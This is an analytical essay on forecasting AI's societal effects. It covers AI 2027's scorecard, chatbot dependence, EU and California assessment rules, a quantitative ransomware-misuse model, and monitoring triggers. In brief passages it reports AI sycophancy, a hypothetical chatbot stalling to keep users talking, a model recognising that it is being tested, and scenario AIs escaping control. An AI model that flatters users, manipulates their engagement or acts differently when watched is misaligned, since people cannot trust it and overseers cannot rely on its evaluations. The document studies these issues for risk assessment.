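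Kokotajlo's longest chain of social predictions failed. In his scenario, governments and campaigns use language models to produce propaganda in 2024, companies train models on what changes people's minds, and by 2026 the internet has split into separate territories, each with its own censorship and opinions. He said he had "basically missed this". He used to attribute the miss to powerful institutions exploiting the technology more slowly than he had feared, but he is no longer sure. The effect might be negligible, or it might be as large as he predicted but hard to see because the people who run networks of fake accounts do not publish their results.

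He also suggested a cause outside AI. In 2021 large technology companies were moderating political speech, and he had assumed that this would continue and provoke a backlash. Instead, moderation became unfashionable, and some companies changed sides. The chain had depended on a political trend that he did not treat as a link.

Some of Daniel Kokotajlo's correct predictions depended on intermediate steps that turned out to be wrong. He expected assistants to come from training language models on games, starting with the board game Diplomacy, but companies trained them on mathematics, programming and web research. He expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 and return in 2026. There was a shortage in 2026, but it had never eased. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists two events that happened years before he expected them: American restrictions on chip exports to China, and an AI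 that played Diplomacy well. Both came in late 2022.

The scenario may be well regarded partly because of selection, since people remember the forecasts that turned out well. If 100 people had written such scenarios in 2021, each with a 2% chance of doing this well by luck, there would have been an 87% chance that at least one succeeded. With ten writers, the chance would have been 18%. Kokotajlo wrote at the time that he knew of no alternative as detailed and clearly more plausible, and he challenged future critics to produce one from 2021. There were therefore probably few competing scenarios, which makes luck a weaker explanation.

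### *AI 2027*

Selection is less of a concern with the sequel, *AI 2027*, because it became famous before anyone could check it. Kokotajlo and four co-authors published it in April 2025. It describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research. *AI 2027* warns that its forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards. Until then it mostly extends existing trends, but from 2027 it predicts that AI will speed up its own development, which would compound errors in the forecast.

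The AI Futures Project has graded its own predictions twice. The results below come from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), except for the last row, which comes from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Claim | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18bn | About $20bn |
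| An AI company is worth $500bn | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's advantage over rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China merges its main AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign by August 2026 |

The AI Futures Project estimated in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed. In August it raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the rise may be because the later grading left out old predictions, including forecasts of benchmark scores for mid-2025 that had been too high.

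One should expect events to lag somewhat behind any scenario built from most-likely steps. Suppose a story has three stages, and each has a 60% chance of taking 6 months and a 40% chance of taking 18. A writer who always picks the likelier duration ends up with a total of 18 months. But the chance that all three stages go that quickly is only 22%, and the average total is 32 months. The authors knew their scenario was fast. They described 2027 as the most likely year for human-level AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

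The errors did not consistently grow further down the chain. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario even though the best benchmark score was well behind it. According to the August grading, the "Coding Automation" described for early 2026 was accurate, while the account of the Chinese government's sudden commitment in mid-2026 was more of a miss. The largest numerical error was in the forecast of how prominent AI would be in public opinion. The authors suspect that they chose a poor survey question, since AI seems more prominent to them, but the AI Digest forecasters erred in the same direction about public concern.

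Kokotajlo's two scenarios, the election fears and Hinton's advice all did worse at anticipating decisions by governments, hospitals or the public than at extending technical or commercial trends. These few cases were chosen for their fame and cannot establish a rule, but they suggest looking at who has to act at each link in the chain, and whether anyone has asked those people what they would do.

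Even present conditions can be hard to assess, and a mistake about them can make a forecast wrong. The scenario's prediction of how much AI would speed up research scored very badly. One of its authors explained in a reply at Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent tally, followed 53 predictions for a year and classed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. The success rate depends heavily on how these are counted. It is 26% if only confirmed predictions count as successes, 51% if those ahead of schedule or on track count too, and 87% if the emerging and not yet testable ones are also excluded from the total.

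The tracker's main finding is that risks arrived before the capabilities that were expected to produce them. Its main example is Mythos, which it matches to Agent-2, a model in the scenario's chapter for January 2027. By that comparison, Mythos came about a year early. But in the scenario an earlier model, Agent-1, is already a good hacker in late 2025, and Mythos came a few months later than that. FutureSearch also points to the Agent-1 passage, and adds that Mythos had not reached the ability to escape and survive on its own that the scenario gives Agent-2.

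Loose matching can make almost any detailed scenario seem accurate. In this one, "AI safety sympathizers" are sidelined or fired in May 2027. FutureSearch compares this with the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused some of its demands. Both involve politics and AI safety, but employees losing their jobs is a different outcome from a company losing government business, and a judge later blocked the Pentagon's decision. A fair grader would have to decide in advance which outcomes would count.

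The chapter for late 2026, "AI Takes Some Jobs", describes turmoil in the market for junior software engineers. Anyone grading it will have to deal with the dispute about junior hiring.

### Emotional reliance on chatbots

The 2019 announcement of GPT-2 mentions "more capable dialogue agents" once, in its list of expected benefits. Such agents became the most widely used product of this technology, and some users grew attached to them in ways that worried their families and the developers. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, alleging that her 14-year-old son's attachment to one of its chatbots had contributed to his suicide. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old brought a similar case against OpenAI. Causes are as hard to separate here as in the job market, because lonely or depressed people may be more likely to confide in a chatbot.

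OpenAI's 2019 list did not include this harm, but other people had named it. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed by how quickly people confided in it. In 2021 a group at DeepMind surveyed the risks of language models and included the danger that users would treat a chatbot as human and trust it too much.

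Kokotajlo came close in the same year. His chapter for 2024 mentions a stereotype, with some basis in reality, of the person "whose only friend is a chatbot and who thinks it's conscious". He also imagined developers who reward a chatbot for long conversations, find that it is stalling to keep people talking, and quickly correct it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered users excessively, and traced the problem partly to training on users' approval. But Kokotajlo treated the lonely user only as a reason hype would fade, and did not predict any resulting harm.

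OpenAI identified emotional reliance as a risk in August 2024, in the safety report for its model GPT-4o. Testers had used language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together", and the company said it would study the risk further. The report gave no estimate of how many users might be affected.

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. A tester who examined a thousand typical users would expect to find one or two such people, but among 800 million weekly users there would be about 1.2 million. OpenAI had known of the risk for at least 14 months by then, and could have started counting these users as soon as it named the risk.

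## What a pre-deployment assessment of a frontier model can be asked to say

There are many more laws and guidelines on AI now than in 2024, but a safety report like the one on GPT-4o, which named a risk without estimating it, would still satisfy most of them.

### What assessments cover now

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets some of the most detailed requirements for frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess whether a model could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and whether it could manipulate people harmfully or escape human control. They must also look for other serious risks to society. For each risk, they describe how the model could lead to harm and estimate the harm's probability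 and severity.

The code therefore requires a causal chain, but it allows estimates in words. A developer may write that a harm is "unlikely" with "high" impact, and hardly any later event could prove that wrong. The code also calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not define these methods and that specialists have not agreed on what they are. Developers must also estimate when they will have a model that reaches the next level of risk. This forecast is easier to score, but it covers only what a model can do, not its effects on society.

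The AI Act also requires a fundamental-rights impact assessment from some users of high-risk systems, but not from the developers of general-purpose models. It applies to three groups of users: public bodies, firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. Before first use, they must describe whom the system is likely to affect and what harms those people face, but they need not give probabilities. This requirement was due to begin in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The fundamental-rights assessment falls under the earlier date.

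California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model might contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A shortage of senior engineers could cost far more than $1 billion and still not count, because it would build up gradually.

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly deal with the start of the chain. They set capability thresholds, such as giving "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon, and commit the companies to extra safeguards once a model reaches them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use similar wording for their lower thresholds on biological weapons. That wording cannot yet be turned into a numerical trigger, partly because estimates are missing for how much AI helps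 at each difficult stage of making a weapon. Specialists also disagree about which stages are necessary and which have substitutes, so it is unclear whether multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives the right answer.

A system card, the report a company publishes with a new model, gives the results of capability tests and other tests, such as how often the model refuses harmful requests, but it gives less space to wider effects. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel et al., 2025) examined 186 reports that developers had published with their models and found that coverage of social impacts was sparse and often superficial, and that reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined. Independent researchers covered some of these subjects better, but only developers have the records needed to assess others.

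The broadest document is ISO/IEC 42005, the guideline that Fröhling and colleagues followed. It covers effects on individuals, groups and society, including those of foreseeable misuse. However, it is only guidance, and an assessor can follow it without giving a probability or date for any effect.

| Document | Who assesses | Part of the chain | Can others check the predictions? |
|---|---|---|---|
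| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | From the model to large-scale harm | Seldom, since words are enough |
| EU fundamental-rights assessment | Some users of high-risk systems | Mainly direct effects on people | Seldom, since it needs no probabilities |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | From the model to a single catastrophe | Only if the developer chooses to give numbers |
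| Company safety frameworks | The company | Capability, before any effect | Capability can be tested, but few predict harm |
| System cards | The company | Capability and behaviour | Others can repeat some tests |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Any organisation that adopts it | Individuals, groups and society | Depends on the assessor |

None of these documents sets the number of causal steps an assessor must trace, which is sensible because such counts are arbitrary. But an assessor who stops after one step has usually met the requirements as fully as one who traces four. In May 2026, more than 100 scientists and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They considered forecasting societal impacts a central goal of risk assessment and thought researchers gave it far too little attention.

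### Putting numbers on misuse

Researchers have come closest to checkable estimates when studying deliberate misuse. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, from simple phishing to espionage by a powerful state. Each model first estimates the harm attackers would do without AI, then how much AI would add.

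One model concerns a gang of about ten criminals who break into a company with 75 to 250 employees, steal its data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. The researchers estimated the chance of success at each step, given that the previous one had succeeded:

| Step | Chance of success without AI |
|---|---|
| Break in through a known software flaw | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% |
| Gain an administrator's powers | 70% |
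| Find the important systems and files | 85% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% |
| Gather the data | 90% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% |
| Copy the data out | 85% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% |

Each step has at least a 50% chance of success, but the chance of completing them all is only 6.4%. The model's other most likely figures are 10 such gangs, each making 200 attempts a year, and an average cost to the victim of $815,000 per successful attack, including recovery. That makes 2,000 attempts, about 128 successes and losses of roughly $104 million a year.

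The quantities are much less certain than the probabilities. The researchers put the number of gangs between 1 and 40 and the number of attempts each gang makes in a year between 75 and 500. Those ranges allow anything from 75 to 20,000 attempts a year, although both quantities are unlikely to be at the same extreme. The estimate of 10 gangs starts from a guess that 700 groups and individuals work with ransomware suppliers, which is then multiplied by four assumed fractions in turn. The researchers therefore drew thousands of values at random from each range and reported the spread of results.

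The researchers used two sets of hacking test problems to estimate the effect of AI. Experts judged how likely each step of an attack would be to succeed if criminals had a model that could solve a given problem. They also judged how the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the damage would change. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. A full set of answers consisted of 50 estimates, each with a range, and the experts revised theirs after a discussion led by superforecasters.

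Improvements at different steps multiply, so testing one capability at a time would miss their combined effect. Suppose a model raised the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 60% and let each gang make 300 attempts a year instead of 200. The first change would multiply losses by 1.2 and the second by 1.5, so together they would raise losses by 80%.

Human experts assessed only the scenario in the table. For the other eight, the researchers used a language model to simulate five kinds of security specialist. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected harm. In the other two, it appeared to reduce the expected harm, partly because of a fault in the method. The ranges for harm without AI had long upper tails, which raise an average. The language model often replaced them with narrower, more even ranges, so the average fell even where the model predicted that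 AI would make little difference.

The weakest step in the calculation is the one from a test score to a criminal's success. No data connect the two, so the experts had to guess, and their guesses differed. In the scenario that both people and the language model assessed, their probabilities differed by 6% on average, but the language model's estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When these estimates were multiplied together, the results for the increase in total harm could differ more than tenfold. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

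The models also leave out how people would respond. They assume that criminals can get round an AI developer's safeguards and that companies do not improve their defences. Other quantitative models also have difficulty representing feedback. Jackson and colleagues discuss Bayesian networks, whose arrows run from causes to effects and cannot loop back unless the method is extended. They also warn that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be related. For example, if some companies are careless about everything, a gang that gets past one defence will probably get past the next.

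Numerical predictions are easier to check than verbal ones. A companion paper on the method, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage when no rise follows. Researchers can then find out which estimate was wrong. If the prediction had been only that damage would rise "significantly", people would probably not have rejected it. Checking will never be easy, though, because reports of the damage from cyberattacks vary widely, and as more criminals use AI it becomes harder to tell what they would have done without it.

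All of this applies to a chain in which an attacker causes a victim financial loss. The companion paper does not claim that the method works for diffuse risks that cascade over time, such as labour market disruption. Jackson and colleagues also exclude labour displacement from their scope. An assessor cannot simply extend the ransomware calculation to the supply of senior engineers, because there is no agreed sequence of steps and no record of how often each step succeeds.

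### Measuring, estimating and watching

An assessor should be able to measure direct effects. The best method is an uplift study, in which researchers give an AI system to some people but not to similar others, and compare how well both groups do the same task. METR ran one with experienced programmers in early 2025. The programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, but they were 19% slower. The tools they used are long out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is a good reason not to rely on users' own estimates. Uplift studies are expensive, however, and they can test only existing systems on tasks that researchers can safely set, which excludes state espionage.

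Tests without human participants are cheaper but may not carry over to real use. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 often wrote that it was probably being tested. Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. A small early release can help because the developer sees how people use the system before millions of them do, much as drug trials begin with a few patients.

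For second-order effects, an assessor can give a range, a date and a baseline. The range should be wide, because a typical numerical prediction in environmental assessments was wrong by a factor of about two, even though those assessments cover familiar kinds of project. A developer with a new kind of product has no reason to expect better, so it should start with a range from half its best estimate to twice that estimate and narrow it only if it has relevant data.

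Probabilities for effects further down the chain are usually of little use. Judging by economists' answers, knowing how capable AI will be would remove only about a twentieth of their uncertainty about growth. An assessor can still list such effects and monitor them. Each entry needs an indicator, something measurable that would change early, and a trigger, a level of the indicator at which somebody has to reassess or act. Effects with no conceivable indicator can stay in the notes.

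Effects should be sorted into these categories by what the available data can support, not by counting links alone. The rise in memory prices was a third-order effect, but someone who knew the chipmakers' capacity and the AI companies' orders could have estimated it. The loss of a programmer's skill after ten years of relying on AI is a first-order effect that no trial before release could measure.

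*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar division for governments. It advises them to base security measures on what models can do, since waiting for an attack would be reckless, and labour policy on effects that have begun to appear. The report, which language models drafted under the direction of RAND researchers, rates forecasts of AI's economic impact among the least robust of the signals it reviews.

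### The coding model

For the chain from a coding model to a shortage of senior engineers, the core of an assessment could fit on one page. The figures here are invented:

| Effect | What the assessment states | Indicator | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms give the model junior programmers' tasks | In a trial, programmers with the model finished such tasks in 35% to 50% less time | Share of customers' small tasks that the model completes | Share passes 50% |
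| Firms hire fewer juniors | In 2028, heavy users will hire between 30% fewer and 10% more juniors than similar firms (80% range) | Yearly survey of customers and other firms | Survey shows a gap of more than 15% |
| Fewer people gain the experience to be senior engineers | Possible in the 2030s; no probability | Number of programmers with three to five years' experience | Number falls 10% below its 2026 level |
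| Software quality or senior engineers' pay changes | Possible; direction of pay unknown | Time taken to fill senior posts | Time rises by half |

The first row reports a measurement, and the second is a forecast that anyone can score in 2029. One range can't show whether the assessor forecasts well, but if a company publishes 20 of them over several products, about 16 should contain the result. If 12 or fewer do, the ranges are probably too narrow, since accurate ranges with independent errors would do that badly only about 3% of the time. Forecasts that all depend on sales of the same model would have related errors, so judging them would take a longer record.

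The survey cannot show what caused a gap in hiring between firms that have adopted AI and firms that have not. It could also miss a fall in junior hiring if both kinds of firm cut back by similar amounts. The assessor should therefore also follow national figures for junior programmers, and say in advance how a fall at both kinds of firm would change the estimate.

The last two rows include no estimate of likelihood, so they cannot turn out right or wrong, but they can still fail if the indicator changes too late. The number of workers with three to five years' experience is a better indicator than the number with ten, because a drop in hiring in 2027 would begin to show in 2030 rather than 2037.

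An audit should have a date and a named auditor from the start. In 2029, the auditor would score the forecasts, check whether anyone had acted on the triggers, and look for important effects that the table had left out. That last task matters because a developer could get a perfect score by forecasting only what it was sure of.

### Setting a trigger

A trigger can go off by mistake. Suppose the hiring survey has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If heavy users are hiring as many juniors as other firms, there is about a 7% chance that a single survey shows them hiring more than 15% fewer. If they are really hiring 20% fewer, the chance is 69%.

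Requiring two such results in a row would cut the false alarm rate to about 0.4%, but it would also cut the chance of catching the real fall within two years to 48% and rule out any warning in the first year. If the trigger only starts a review, one survey is enough because a false alarm does little harm. If the trigger obliges the company to withdraw the model, the second survey is worth waiting for.

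Sarma and colleagues favour concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. But they warn against "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and other milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, and no single one led to a dramatic change in policy. People disagree about what a threshold means once AI has crossed it, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody could have foreseen.

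A reasonable compromise is for the company to commit in advance to a review but not to a particular remedy. It could promise to publish an explanation, a new forecast and a decision within 90 days of a trigger, even if the decision is to do nothing. This would be less demanding than automatic withdrawal but harder to ignore than a promise to "study the risk further".

Some useful indicators take little effort to collect. Dai and colleagues (2026) analysed posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and found a sharp rise in talk of attachment and emotional dependence nearly six months before the mainstream press reported the problem. People who post on Reddit are not typical users, so the count could not be used to estimate how common dependence was, but OpenAI could have used it to decide when to start a proper survey.

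### Precaution without a forecast

Critics of this approach may object that some remote harms are so severe that a developer should guard against them without waiting for an estimate or an indicator. Simple arithmetic partly supports them. If a precaution costs *C*, the harm would cost *L*, and the precaution removes a fraction *r* of the risk, it is worthwhile on average when the probability *p* of the harm satisfies

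$$p > \frac{C}{rL}$$

Suppose a delay costs $50 million and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. If the delay would certainly prevent the catastrophe, it is worth its cost whenever the probability of catastrophe is above 0.05%. If it removes only a tenth of the risk, the probability has to exceed 0.5%. The delay is therefore worth its cost in both cases even if an assessor cannot tell whether the probability is 2% or 20%.

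But the calculation still requires a forecast of *r*, the difference the precaution would make. A delay may achieve nothing if a competitor releases a similar model the next month. Sarma and colleagues add that a large enough catastrophe can justify almost any precaution, and that caution has downsides that are easy to overlook. Strict rules may favour large companies or keep useful tools from people defending computer networks, and nobody can count the inventions researchers never attempted. Anthropic tried to reduce the harm to network defenders by giving them Mythos Preview first.

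The argument for a precaution is strongest when it is easy to carry out, clearly reduces the risk, or has other benefits. Testing whether a model can help make a pathogen meets all three conditions. It is harder to justify withholding a coding model on the grounds that it might weaken the programming profession in 2040, because its maker cannot say whether withholding it would change anything.

### Present harms

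Long lists of possible harms could also distract people from harms already happening. UNICEF reported in 2026 that 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. The scientists at the Singapore meeting thought developers could probably have prevented some recent incidents with methods they already had. A company that neglects those methods while it works on the outer ring of a futures wheel has the wrong priorities.

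It makes more sense to keep speculative harms on the list than to remove them, because current harms were often speculative once, as emotional reliance on chatbots was, and removing them would save little effort. The table can list each remote effect with an indicator and a person responsible for it, with no money spent on prevention until the indicator moves. Most of the budget then goes to harms that somebody has measured.

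This rule would also change how assessments treat catastrophic misuse, which takes up much of company frameworks although large AI-enabled attacks have been rare. Catastrophic misuse should still get that much space when tests show that a model gives dangerous help, because the first link in the chain has then been measured and the harm could be enormous.

### Models that cannot be recalled

Monitoring is useful only if someone can still respond to what it finds. Nobody can recall published weights, and other people can remove the safeguards. By common benchmarks, the best models with published weights are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones. A yearly survey that takes six months to publish could need 18 months to show a fall in junior hiring. By then, withdrawing the closed model might have little effect, because firms could download one that was nearly as good.

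Developers who plan to publish weights therefore have to do more beforehand. They can retrain a copy for harmful purposes to learn what criminals could make of it. They can also offer the model through their own servers for some months first, which gives them usage records while they can still decide not to publish the weights. Neither measure would reveal a slow effect on careers.

Slow effects need a response that still works after the model has spread. A government can subsidise junior posts or pay for training even if the model can't be recalled. Sarma and colleagues point out that unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years of legislation and administration to build, so governments need to prepare them before the indicator moves. The list of remote effects is therefore useful well before anyone knows which will happen, because it shows which programmes would take longest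 to set up.

### Developers as their own examiners

A developer that chooses the questions, makes the forecasts and scores them can easily make itself look good. AI companies have already used some of that freedom. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not learn this until the company announced its o3 model's score. Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick in a public ranking that differed substantially from the version people could download. Some companies have also revised their safety frameworks after their models crossed earlier risk thresholds, perhaps for good reasons, but a company is only weakly committed to a threshold it can change.

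Sarma and colleagues think forecasters should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. But a completely independent forecaster would not know which tasks customers give the model, because only the developer has that information. A practical arrangement is for the developer to supply usage records and make the forecasts, and for an outside body to approve the questions, keep a dated copy of the forecasts and score them. The same body could survey firms that don't use the model, since the developer has no records about them.

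Outside examiners need access to do this well, and developers worry about leaks. Engineers know how to build systems that let examiners test a model without seeing its weights and keep the developer from seeing which tests they ran. Few such systems are in use, and they cover the model's behaviour. The hiring survey needs only annual funding, not access to confidential information.
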